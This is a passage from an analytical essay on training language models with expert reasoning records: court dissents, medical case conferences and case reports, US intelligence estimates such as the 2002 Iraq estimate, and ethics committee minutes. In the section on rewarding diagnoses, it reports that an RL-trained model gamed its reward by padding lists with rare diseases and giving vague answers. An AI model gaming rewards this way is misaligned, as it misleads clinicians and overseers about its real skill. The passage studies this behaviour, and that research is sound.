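| Exercise | What the model produces | Where its doubt appears | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | A probability for each result | In the probability | It copies the make-up of the panel and learns no reasons |
| Paired opinions | One side's reasons, then that side's answer | In its choice of which side to argue | It becomes an advocate for a random side |
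| Writing the opposing opinion | The best case against an opinion it has read | Nowhere, because the exercise fixes the side | It learns to defend any result |

Hamilton ran an early trial that comes close to training on paired opinions. He first trained GPT-2, a 2019 model, on unanimous Supreme Court decisions, then trained nine copies of it, each on the opinions of one justice, including dissents. Each copy received the topic of a new case, wrote an opinion and voted, and the majority vote served as the prediction. These predictions were correct for 60% of 96 decisions, compared with 54% for a single model trained only on majority opinions.

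The difference is about six cases and could be luck, and the models supported their opinions with invented precedents. Each copy imitated one justice, and the program settled disagreements by counting votes, so no model had to do the hard part of weighing one opinion against another. Zheng and colleagues mention a more recent project, JudgeMeNot, which also aims to imitate individual judges, by adapting models to their reasoning in Hebrew.

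Some evidence suggests that models understand an opinion better when they read it beside an opposing one. In LePhilBench, all ten models matched the annotators' descriptions of the authors more closely when they read both opinions together than when they read each one alone. The annotators had also read the opinions in pairs, which may explain part of the improvement. The experiment did not involve training.

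Current models can already write an argument for either side on request, as Suttle and Lillis's advocates did, so practice at writing dissents would help only if it improved the arguments. In Abu Shairah's exercise, the model supplies the reasons for a court's verdict. If an editor reversed the verdict, the model would be practicing dissent, but it would still be learning to justify a result it was given.

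The exercise becomes more useful if the model has to decide the case afterwards. It could write both opinions in *Ross*, then write a ruling and answer the losing side's best point. A developer could then change one fact and check whether the right part of the reasoning changes. If a thermometer in the car had read 120°F, the majority's main objection would largely disappear, and the model should uphold the conviction. If the day had reached only 70°F, Deahl's appeal to common knowledge would be much weaker, but Shanker's objection would stand. A model that had learned only to sound like each judge might write the same two opinions again.

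## Medical case conferences and case reports

In a medical case conference, also called a clinicopathological conference, a physician reasons aloud about a case, and then colleagues reveal the diagnosis. The diagnosis usually provides an independent check on the physician's reasoning, whereas a split court decision gives a model two arguments and no independent way to tell which is better.

A physician who reasons through a case before learning the diagnosis can't pick reasons to fit it, which guards against one kind of hindsight. If the physician is wrong, the published case still contains the mistaken argument alongside the right answer, and a model could learn from both.

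### The hindsight that remains

Somebody who knew the answer chose the case and decided which details to include. The physician therefore knows that there is a diagnosis to find and that it probably isn't a common illness like flu. Even a normal result can be a clue, because "no swollen lymph nodes" means that a doctor thought they were worth checking. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* reports that removing the normal findings from 377 recent conferences made models' first-choice diagnoses about 2–3% less accurate. Some of that drop must reflect lost evidence, though, since normal results also rule out diseases.

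Missing results can also be clues. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) turned 304 case conferences into interactive exercises. A doctor or a model starts with two or three sentences about the patient and has to ask for everything else. A second model, the gatekeeper, answers from the full case. At first it replied "Not Available" when someone requested a test that the published case didn't mention, which hinted that the request was on the wrong track. The team then had the gatekeeper invent results consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of its answers, flagged eight as possible problems, and decided that none gave away the diagnosis. The drawback is that a model with access to the diagnosis now invents some of the evidence.

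Some physicians at these conferences also knew the answer beforehand or had treated the patient. An editor building a training set would have to find and remove those cases.

### Turning case reports into training data

Doctors also publish case reports in journals, which are far more numerous than case conferences. These reports lack the conference's main safeguard, because doctors write them after the diagnosis is known. *MedCaseReasoning* used case reports to train models, starting from free articles published since 2005.

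| Filter | Reports left |
|---|---|
| All free case reports found | 98,994 |
| Contains the word "differential" | 28,313 |
| Presents the patient adequately, discusses at least two plausible diseases and names a final diagnosis | 19,428 |
| Passes another model's check for invented facts and implausible cases | 14,489 |

A language model divided each report into a presentation that stops before the diagnosis, a numbered list of the authors' reasons with quotations, and the diagnosis itself. Four physicians reviewed 100 of the results. They found no invented details in 98% and thought the diagnosis was faithful to the article and reasonably inferable in 92%.

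The researchers used 13,092 cases for training and set aside 897 for testing. Because a numbered list of reasons doesn't read like continuous reasoning, they had each model turn the lists into connected prose for its own training, with instructions to add nothing. A stronger model might have added medical opinions that weren't in the lists.

The researchers scored the reasoning by recall, the share of the report's reasons that also appear in the model's reasoning. If *R* is the set of reasons in a report and *T* the set in the model's trace, recall for that case is

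|*R* ∩ *T*| / |*R*|,

and the overall score is the average across cases. In one case, a patient became psychotic after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which makes copper build up in the body. The report's authors ruled out a return of Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and drug use or another illness, and concluded that the patient had schizophrenia. Before training, a Llama model covered only the first of these reasons and blamed the transplant, for a recall of 1/3. After training, it covered all three and answered schizophrenia. A model that scored 1/3 on one case and 3/3 on another would have an average recall of 67%.

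The table gives percentages before and after training. A case counts as correctly diagnosed if at least one of ten attempts was right. The 302 conference cases came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and none appeared in the training data.

| Starting model | Recall of reasons | Correct, 897 case reports | Correct, 302 conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32.4 → 48.6 | 28.7 → 42.5 | 12.3 → 25.2 |
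| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.1 → 48.5 | 33.2 → 47.9 | 21.2 → 30.8 |
| MedReason-8B | 40.7 → 52.2 | 38.2 → 50.1 | 29.5 → 34.8 |

The paper's abstract gives average relative gains of 29% for accuracy and 41% for recall. The two figures seem to be swapped, because the detailed results work out to about 41% for accuracy and 29% for recall. The improvement on the conferences matters more than either figure, since those cases are longer and come from a different source.

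However, ten attempts are generous, since a patient would usually get only one. On a single attempt at the conference cases, Llama's score rose from 7.0% to 16.9%, but MedReason's rose only from 16.9% to 17.9%.

MedReason is a Llama model that other researchers trained on medical reasoning written by stronger models. Comparing it with the Llama model trained on clinicians' reasoning gives a rough comparison between generated text and institutional records. On a single attempt at the conference cases, both models reached 16.9%. On the case reports, the model trained on clinicians' reasoning did slightly better, at 27.8% against 24.8%, but those cases resembled its training data. The two training sets also differed in much besides who wrote the reasoning, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support the idea that generated reasoning is better for diagnosis.

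The researchers do not report training a model on the same cases and diagnoses without the reasons. Much of the improvement may therefore come from practice at naming unusual diseases from long descriptions, rather than from the reasons.

### Why matching a doctor's reasons proves little

Recall doesn't penalise bad reasons. A model that discusses thirty diseases will probably mention the three in the report, and across the models tested, longer traces had higher recall (a correlation of 0.79). The researchers had a sensible motive for ignoring extra reasons, since a published report rarely lists every valid one. If any of a model's ten attempts at a case reached the right diagnosis, they scored the trace from a correct attempt, so models that solved more cases had more of their successful reasoning scored.

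A bigger problem is that the published reasons may rest on facts the model isn't given. In one example from the dataset, screening finds a suspicious area in a 47-year-old woman's breast. A needle biopsy shows an early cancer of the milk ducts, and she chooses to have the breast removed. The presentation stops there. The diagnosis is sebaceous carcinoma, a rare tumour, and the listed reasons are that its cells look like those of oil glands and don't produce glycogen. Neither finding is in the presentation, and both presumably came from the tissue removed in surgery. A model trained on this example learns to cite evidence it doesn't have, like the legal model that credited a defendant with surrendering. The automatic check was supposed to reject such cases but didn't reject this one.

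The diagnosis can also leak into the case presentation, as the outcome did in the tribunal summaries. In *CUPCase*, Perets, Ben Shoham and colleagues (2025) had a model delete the diagnosis from 3,562 case reports, but five reports in a sample of 35 still contained it. They repeated the deletion, telling the model which diagnosis to remove, and found no failures in another 35. With a sample that small, the failure rate could still be about 8%.

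Even a case report with no leaks and no missing facts is written by someone who knows the outcome. If the doctors spent two weeks treating the wrong disease, the author can reduce that to a sentence or leave it out. The report then reads as an orderly series of alternatives, with reasons for rejecting each. The trained Llama adopted this style, writing that one possibility after another "was excluded".

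A better test would edit the facts, as Kang's team did with criminal cases. For example, the transplant patient's report could be changed so that the level of tacrolimus in the blood rose just before the psychosis began. A model that reasons from the evidence should then suspect the drug, but one that has learned how case reports usually sound might still rule it out.

### Strong results without special training

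Other researchers used the conferences as examples and tests without training a model on them. *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* describes CaBot, a system that writes a discussion in the style of a conference physician and can turn it into a narrated slide show. For each new case, CaBot retrieves the two most similar past conferences, much as a court looks up precedents. It gives their discussions to a general-purpose model, OpenAI's o3 in most of the experiments, as examples to imitate. The model can then search about 1.6 million abstracts of medical papers.

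Five physicians compared CaBot's discussions of 31 cases with those of the original experts, without knowing which was which. They identified the source correctly for only 16 of the 62 texts. Guessing would have been right about half the time, so they evidently tended to mistake the model's discussions for the experts'. One physician credited CaBot with "human speech patterns" and complained of "AI speech patterns" in a human's text. The physicians also rated the discussions of 22 of the cases on the overall quality of the differential diagnosis, the justification for each disease, the citations and how engaging the text was. CaBot's ratings were better on all four.

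The ratings show that a model can write a discussion that doctors find convincing, as the sceptics would expect, but not that the discussion is sound. Medicine at least has answers to check against, and the same team built a set of tests, CPC-Bench, from 7,102 conferences held between 1923 and 2025. Ten physicians each annotated 20 cases, with two physicians per case. They marked each stage of the patient's illness, each test, and whether its result was abnormal or explicitly normal. The researchers used these annotations to develop and check a model that annotated the rest.

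CPC-Bench has 47,648 questions in ten tasks, three of which involve images. The other seven include producing a differential diagnosis, finding the paper that supports a medical claim, and planning the next tests. In one task, the model lists evidence for and against each disease, and the score covers both the share of the expert's points that the model found and the share of the model's points that the expert also made. Padding the answer therefore lowers the score. But in the test-planning task, a plan that includes everything the doctors did earns full marks, even if it adds many needless tests.

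In another task, the model is given the case in stages. o3 included the right disease in its list 27% of the time after the first stage, and this rose by 28 percentage points by the fifth. The model was probably using the new evidence, although a longer extract also makes a memorized case easier to recognize. The team found similar performance on cases published after the models' training ended, which makes memorization a less likely explanation.

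The best current results come from Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes it as coordinating a simulated panel of clinical experts. The panel decides what to ask the patient and which tests to order. In the 2025 version, one model played all five members of the panel. One member kept a ranked list of diseases, another looked for evidence against the top-ranked one, and a third objected to expensive tests.

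In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Used alone, o3 focused on a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitizer and confirmed the diagnosis, at an estimated cost of $795.

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reported that the current version correctly diagnosed 83% of the 304 conference cases. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). The comparison was with individual physicians, whereas a hospital would send many of these patients to specialists.

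Like CaBot, the 2025 version of MAI-DxO relied on instructions to an existing model rather than retraining. Both systems' success is good evidence that models can weigh medical evidence, but it can't show that they learned to do so from training on conferences. If anything, it makes special training less urgent, because a strong general model with a good procedure already outperforms the small models trained on case reports.

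### Rewarding the diagnosis

Because these cases have answers, a developer can also use reinforcement learning to train a model to find its own reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 959 Chinese pathology cases and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model was first given the patient's history and the tissue's appearance under a microscope. It had to list up to ten possible diseases in order of likelihood and request tests to distinguish them. It then had to choose a diagnosis using the test results.

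If the right disease is in position *i* of a list of *n*, the main reward is

exp(−*i*/τ) / [exp(−1/τ) + exp(−2/τ) + … + exp(−*n*/τ)],

and it is zero if the disease is missing. A correct diagnosis on its own always earns 1. At the top of a list of ten, it earns 0.71 when τ is 0.8 and 0.49 when τ is 1.5. Hua's team used the lower value before the test results and the higher one afterwards, so a long list cost the model more once it had the evidence to shorten it.

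The model found ways to earn reward without diagnosing better. It added rare diseases to every list in case one was right, and it gave vague answers that matched many diseases. The researchers penalized answers that contradicted basic facts, such as a disease that the patient's sex made impossible. They caught vague answers by checking whether an answer matched most of the diseases that the original doctors had considered and rejected. This check can work even if the doctors' stated reasons weren't what led them to the diagnosis, so the sceptics' main objection doesn't apply to it.

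On 386 new cases, the trained model's first list included the right disease 65% of the time, and its final diagnosis was right 38% of the time. A model of the same size trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning scored 50% and 30%. With a simpler reward, which gave 1 for the right disease anywhere in the list, the first list was right almost as often (62%), but only 31% of final diagnoses were correct. The cases were the same, so the way the reward treated uncertainty evidently mattered.

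The skill barely transferred to MedQA, a set of general medical exam questions, where the model's score went from 53.5% to 52.5% in English and from 82.8% to 82.9% in Chinese. Hua's team had real test results for only 287 of the 959 cases. For others, a simulator given the right diagnosis supplied results, as Microsoft's gatekeeper did.

### Too many rare diseases

Hua's model padded its lists with rare diseases because doing so increased its reward, but the records are also skewed toward them. Doctors mostly publish a case because the disease is rare, a common disease looked unusual, or a treatment had an unexpected effect. The conferences have a similar bias. Nori and colleagues note that none of their 304 patients turned out to be healthy, so they couldn't measure how often their system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person.

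Suppose a test is positive in 90% of people with a certain disease and 5% of people without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 90/5 = 18. If one in five patients in the published cases has the disease, a positive result raises the odds from 1:4 to 18:4, a probability of 82%. If only one in 1,000 patients at an ordinary clinic has it, the odds rise from 1:999 to 18:999, a probability of about 1.8%. A model that weighed the test result correctly but assumed the disease was as common as in the published cases could tell clinic patients who tested positive that they probably had it, when about 98% of them didn't.

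This bias is easier to correct than the selection bias in court cases, because health services measure how common many diseases are, while nobody counts most private settlements. A developer could add ordinary patients' cases to the training data or give the model the local disease rates.

Results on ordinary patients are encouraging so far. On more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. Another study, described in Smithsonian magazine, gave an early version of OpenAI's o1 real hospital records instead of curated cases. The model was right or close in 67% of cases and physicians in 55%, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). The lead was much smaller than on the conferences, but o1 is also a much older system than MAI-DxO.

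The bias is an advantage for some patients. CaBot also read referral letters for 72 people whose own doctors had been unable to explain their illnesses, and it named the right or suspected category of disease for 50 of them. But some letters already mentioned the diagnosis. CaBot named the right category in 10 of 26 cases where the letter did not.

### A hidden fact is not a conflict of values

Most of these cases have one right diagnosis, which was true before anyone found it and was eventually confirmed. Good results on them show that a model can weigh uncertain evidence, which is one part of judgment under ambiguity. They are little evidence of how it would handle a case like that of Sartre's student, who had to choose between staying with his mother and joining the Free French, because more information wouldn't settle that choice.

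Values enter the Microsoft exercise through the cost of tests. In 2025, one version of the system was right 79.9% of the time at about $2,400 per patient, and another was right 85.5% of the time at about $7,200. Each extra correct diagnosis therefore cost roughly $85,000. Whether that is worth paying depends on how treatable the disease is, how much the patient would suffer from the tests, and what else the hospital could do with the money, so neither the accuracy score nor the pathologist's diagnosis is enough to decide it.

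The woman with the breast tumour also had to decide whether to have genetic testing, a question that a tissue sample could not settle. Her mother had had both breast and ovarian cancer, and the doctors suspected an inherited risk, but the patient declined the test. A doctor might have to weigh her wish not to know against the interests of relatives who could share the risk, and hospitals sometimes take such questions to an ethics committee. The reasons in the training example deal only with which tumour she had, so a model that learned them perfectly would still have no practice in advising her about the test.

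## Published intelligence estimates

Intelligence analysts, like physicians at a case conference, have to commit to a judgment before they know the answer. They may not learn it for years, if ever. The best-known records of their reasoning are the US National Intelligence Estimates, which give the president and other senior officials the intelligence agencies' joint view on questions such as whether a foreign government is building a nuclear weapon.

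An estimate's main conclusions appear in its key judgments, which are a few pages long. Words such as "probably" express how likely each conclusion is, and confidence levels (high, moderate or low) describe how good the evidence for it is. An agency that disagrees can add an alternative view, much as a judge can dissent. With estimates, though, later events may show which side was right.

### From words to percentages

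In March 1951, an estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that produced the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which was much higher than the official had assumed. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

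Kent and a colleague drew up a chart that matched five phrases to ranges of probability. Some of his colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", thought this gave language a false precision, and he gave up trying to make the chart a standard. In a survey published by the CIA, 240 analysts and 63 policy officers largely agreed on what "likely" and "probable" meant but not on what "possible" meant.

The current US scale comes from Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). (ODNI is the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies.)

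| Terms in Directive 203 | Range | Nearest phrase on Kent's chart | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Almost certainly not | 2–12% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | None | |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Probably not | 20–40% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Chances about even | 40–60% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Probable | 63–87% |
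| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | None | |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 87–99% |

An analyst who followed Kent's chart could call a 90% chance "almost certain", while the directive would make it "very likely". Training data drawn from several decades of estimates would therefore use the same words for different odds, and many older estimates followed no chart at all. Estimates also often state a judgment without a probability word. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, studied 50 words in key judgments since the 1950s and found that analysts used "will" the most, over 700 times. Some of those uses may come after "probably", but a "will" with no qualifier would train a model to sound certain about the future.

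The directive also separates likelihood from confidence. An analyst can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, or can judge an attack likely but with low confidence because the only source is doubtful. To avoid confusion, the directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence. A model has to learn this distinction, or it may treat "low confidence" as "unlikely".

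The mistaken October 2002 estimate on Iraq and the attacks of September 11, 2001 led Congress to demand better standards in 2004, and ODNI put them into a 2007 version of the directive. National Intelligence University lists the Iraq estimate among those that used confidence levels without explaining them.

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

The Parliament of Australia's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* reprints the declassified key judgments. Most agencies thought Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade unless stopped. Their main evidence was Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminium tubes, which they believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium.

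The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research dissented. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them, but it saw no compelling case that Iraq had a comprehensive programme. It declined to predict when Iraq might have a weapon. It thought the tubes were probably for artillery rockets, because Iraq wanted so many of them, had tested them in ways that didn't suit centrifuges, and had made little effort to hide the purchase.

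The Energy Department, which has the government's main nuclear expertise, also thought the tubes were probably for rockets, but it agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. According to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, part of a presidential inquiry into the failure, the department relied on other evidence, including purchases of magnets and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The State Department bureau called the uranium reports "highly dubious", and the agencies later withdrew those about Niger because they rested on forged documents.

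| | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| Energy Department | Probably not | Yes |
| State Department bureau | Probably not | At most, in a limited way |
| Investigators after the 2003 invasion | No evidence of it | No |

The last row comes from the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear*, which concluded that Saddam ended the programme in 1991 and found no sign of a concerted effort to restart it. The group thought 81-millimetre rockets best explained the tubes. A training score based only on the final answer would give the Energy Department no credit, although the department was right about the tubes, the most important piece of evidence.

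The WMD Commission blamed the majority's error mainly on an assumption. In November 1990 the agencies had thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s, and after the Gulf War they learned that it had been much closer. Analysts in 2002 were determined not to be fooled again. The Army's rocket specialists didn't know that the tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. One CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused, saying it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

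When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, some analysts called this a cover story and counted it as further evidence of a nuclear purpose. But Iraq would probably have said the same thing whether or not it was true, so the statement should not have changed the analysts' view.

### What a model would learn from the majority alone

In October 2002, the US government published an unclassified version of its classified estimate on Iraq's weapons programs. CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) kept the majority's conclusions but left out much of the doubt.

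| Subject | Classified key judgments | Public key judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits of the evidence | The agencies lack specific information on many key aspects | No such admission |
| What the agencies can't see | "We judge that we are seeing only a portion" of Iraq's efforts | "Baghdad hides large portions" of them |
| The tubes | The Energy Department and the State Department bureau disagree, and the bureau gives reasons | "Some" specialists disagree, with no reasons |
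| Iraq's drones | The Air Force's intelligence director doubts that they are mainly for chemical or biological attack | "Most analysts" think they are probably for biological attack |

In 2004 a Senate committee concluded that removing the caveats had misrepresented the agencies' judgments to the public, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

A model trained on the public version would learn to treat a possible use as the intended one, because the text goes quickly from saying the tubes could work in centrifuges to saying most specialists think that is their purpose. It would learn that somebody disagreed, but not what kind of evidence might settle the disagreement. The classified version is much better training material because the bureau explains what it found unconvincing. An editor could pair the two versions and train a model to prefer the one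 that states what the analysts don't know.

If the editor adds the later findings, a model trained on the dissent may just learn to trust the State Department bureau, or dissenters in general. The bureau's printed dissent dealt only with the nuclear programme, but the estimate was also wrong about chemical and biological weapons.

The case gives some support to the sceptics' view of written reasons. The estimate presents the tubes as evidence for its conclusion, while the Commission found that analysts read the tubes that way largely because they already assumed the conclusion. But in December 2000 the agencies still saw no major steps towards rebuilding the programme, and they began to change their minds only after learning of the tubes in 2001. Estimates written before the outcome is known are free of hindsight, but analysts can still fit the evidence to what they already believe.

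### Why one event can't separate skill from luck

The usual way to score a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast *f* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

(*f* − *o*)².

The 2002 estimate gave no percentage for its claim that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, but suppose the majority had put the probability at 0.7 and the State Department bureau at 0.3. Iraq was not rebuilding it, so the majority would score 0.7² = 0.49 and the bureau 0.3² = 0.09, with lower scores being better.

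That result alone doesn't show that the bureau had better judgment. If a type of event happens 70% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0.7 is exactly right, but one who always says 0.3 will still get the better score on 30% of single events. Over 25 independent events, the worse forecaster gets the better overall score only about 2% of the time. The estimate's many wrong judgments about Iraq can't be treated as independent events, because most of them shared the assumption that Saddam was hiding weapons.

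Some forecasts can't be scored. The prediction that Iraq would have a weapon within the decade applied only if nobody stopped it, and that condition no longer held after the 2003 invasion.

### How accurate analysts usually are

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts made between March 2005 and December 2011 by a Canadian unit that gave numerical probabilities for most of its predictions. One forecast gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Yirka (2014), in *Researchers measure accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, reports that the forecasts dealt with the Middle East and Africa and came from two teams in Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, where Barnes used to work.

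For 94% of the forecasts, the analysts were on the right side of 50%. Their average Brier score was 0.074, which Mandel and Barnes split into three parts:

0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016.

A forecaster who gave every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, would score 0.240. Telling events that would happen apart from those that wouldn't improved the score by 0.182, and poor calibration worsened it by 0.016. The square root of that penalty gives a typical gap of about 12.7 percentage points between the stated probability and how often events given that probability happened.

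Most of that gap came from underconfidence. The analysts hedged more than they needed to, especially on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes found that they could reduce the gap to 4.6 points by making the forecasts more extreme, such as by replacing 75% with 90% and 90% with 100%. They chose these replacements using the same forecasts they tested them on, so new forecasts would probably improve less. Changing forecasts to 100% would also be dangerous in training that uses the logarithmic penalty from pretraining, because that penalty is infinite when a forecast of 100% is wrong, whereas the Brier score is 1.

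The researchers left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because it was unclear whether the event had happened. Giving those forecasts partial scores raised the average score only to 0.090, so the exclusions don't explain the good result.

Easy questions might explain the forecasts' accuracy. In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) pointed out that 59% of the forecasts looked less than six months ahead, and that more than half scored 0 or 0.01. They noted that the weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix than in St Louis, and that the coders had judged the difficulty of the questions in retrospect. Political experts did much worse in Tetlock's earlier research, but many of their forecasts looked five years ahead or more.

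In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes extended their work to 3,622 forecasts, most of which gave no numerical probability. They could translate 2,013 of them into probabilities, and again found the forecasts very accurate but somewhat underconfident. They found no evidence that easy topics explained the results, and the key judgments were as accurate as the other forecasts. The remaining 44% were too vague to code or otherwise unsuitable, and a model trained on the reports would learn from those forecasts too.

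### Structured techniques

Since the Iraq failure, US agencies have encouraged analysts to use set procedures to counter bias. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses, which the CIA veteran Richards Heuer devised. The analyst lists possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. For the tubes, part of the table might have looked like this.

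| Evidence | If the tubes were for centrifuges | If the tubes were for rockets |
|---|---|---|
| They could work in a centrifuge | Expected | Possible |
| They matched Iraq's declared rockets in size and alloy | A surprising coincidence | Expected |
| Iraq bought them with little secrecy | Surprising | Expected |
| Iraq said they were for rockets | Expected | Expected |
| Iraq demanded very precise manufacturing | Odd, since centrifuge use would require altering them | Odd, though inexperienced engineers often ask for too much precision |

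The table shows that the evidence favours rockets and that Iraq's own explanation doesn't help to decide the question. But the method only works if somebody knows the size of the rockets. It also leaves analysts to decide what "fits" means. *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (Mandel and Tetlock, 2018) points out that one analyst might ask how likely the evidence is given the explanation, while another asks how likely the explanation is given the evidence. These probabilities can be very different, as the example of the test for a rare disease showed.

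Heuer doubted that the technique needed testing and preferred to rely on common sense. Mandel and Tetlock describe an experiment in which analysts trained to use it gave less coherent probabilities than analysts left to their own methods. Their probabilities for the parts didn't add up to their probability for the whole. For example, an analyst might put the chance of a coup at 20%, but give 15% to a coup by the army and 15% to a coup by anyone else. Mandel and Tetlock are critics of these techniques, and one experiment can't settle whether the techniques help with a problem like the tubes. But the result is a reason not to assume that a model trained to fill in such tables would judge better.

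The evidence for teaching probability itself is stronger. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers et al., 2015) reports on a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Training in probabilistic reasoning and working in a team that discussed its reasons were among the main predictors of accuracy. The participants were more intelligent and better informed than average, but the result suggests people can learn some of the skill of judging uncertain facts.

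### Training on outcomes

Forecasts are well suited to reinforcement learning because a developer can score them without deciding whose reasoning was best. A model could read a question and the evidence available at the time, state a probability, and receive a reward of 1 minus the Brier score. If an event has a true probability *p*, the average Brier score of a forecast *f* is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*²,

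which is lowest when *f* equals *p*. So the model can't gain on average by exaggerating its certainty, although it may need thousands of questions before luck evens out.

This reward does not depend on the reasons for a forecast, but intelligence estimates could supply examples of such reasons. A developer could first train a model on the estimates' arguments and alternative views, then score its forecasts on new questions. Comparing this model with one trained only on outcomes would show whether the arguments improved its forecasts.

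*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of where research on language models in intelligence work has concentrated. It reviews 74 studies of work with publicly available information and related investigations, which dealt extensively with collecting and analysing information but much less with verifying it, reporting it or supporting decisions. More than twenty of them listed invented facts as a concern, but researchers had measured their frequency in only one complete system.

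### What governments release, and when

Developers can train only on estimates that governments have released, and releases can be slow and incomplete. For example, the White House published the key judgments of the Iraq estimate in July 2003. When the National Security Archive (2004), a research group, asked for the whole estimate, the CIA sent 93 pages, only 14 of which had any text. Fuller versions came out in January 2015 and December 2018, according to The Black Vault's *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. By then the outcome was well known, so a model would probably have memorized it.

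Redaction can also remove a fact that an argument depends on. The Energy Department argued that the tubes' walls were too thick for one of the centrifuge designs the CIA had in mind. The WMD Commission's report includes this argument but omits the maximum thickness because the figure is classified. A model trained on this passage could learn that two agencies disagreed about a measurement, but not which was right.

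Famous failures are also more likely to become public than routine successes, because an estimate that helps to start a war attracts inquiries and requests for documents. Most of the Canadian forecasts were good, but Mandel and Barnes could quote only a few edited examples. Outsiders can't correct for this by weighting the published estimates, because they don't know how many secret ones there are or how many proved right.

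A model that learned mainly from failures might overcorrect, as Tetlock and Mellers say agencies do when politicians punish them for a mistake. Analysts underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 1990, then overestimated them in 2002. A model trained on the inquiries into the 2002 error might become so suspicious of thin evidence that it would miss a real programme like the one in 1990.

Governments could reduce the problem by releasing the probability and outcome of every forecast, with enough detail to identify the question, while keeping sources secret. That would give developers a fair sample to train on. But it would leave out the analysts' reasons, which are the main advantage of estimates over the results of forecasting tournaments.

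## Ethics committee deliberations

Later events can rarely show that an ethics committee's advice was wrong, as they did for the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq. If a patient refuses an operation and dies, his death doesn't prove that the committee should have told the doctors to operate, because he may have preferred to die without it.

Hospital ethics committees advise on the care of particular patients. According to Pope's *Legal Briefing* (2011), they grew out of groups that approved abortions or allocated scarce dialysis treatment in the 1960s. When New Jersey's highest court ruled in 1976 on whether doctors could switch off Karen Ann Quinlan's ventilator, it suggested that committees rather than courts should review such decisions. New York now requires each committee to have at least five members, including a doctor, a nurse and someone with no ties to the hospital.

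Most of these committees only advise. American Medical News (2008) reported that in 2000 the American society for clinical ethicists called it "authoritarian" to treat ethics consultants as the main moral decision-makers. The society wanted consultants to help identify "a range of morally acceptable options" instead. *Is there a need for a clear advice?* (Schmitz, Groß and Pauli, 2021) studies a German service where giving a recommendation is optional, so some of its consultations have no verdict for a model to learn.

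Research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, judge studies on people before the studies begin. They approve a study, reject it, or give a provisional opinion with a list of changes. An English committee has up to 18 members and considers about six studies in a four-hour meeting.

### What the notes record and why few people see them

Trace and Kolstoe (2017), in *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review*, analysed the minutes of English research ethics committees. The minutes summarise the discussion and list what the researchers must change, but they don't show who spoke or how the discussion developed. The section on the decision was usually much more detailed than the section on the discussion. Some minutes had "No issues were raised in this area" under a heading, then gave an issue from that area as a reason for the decision. Trace and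 Kolstoe couldn't tell why discussions that looked alike in the minutes had led to different opinions.

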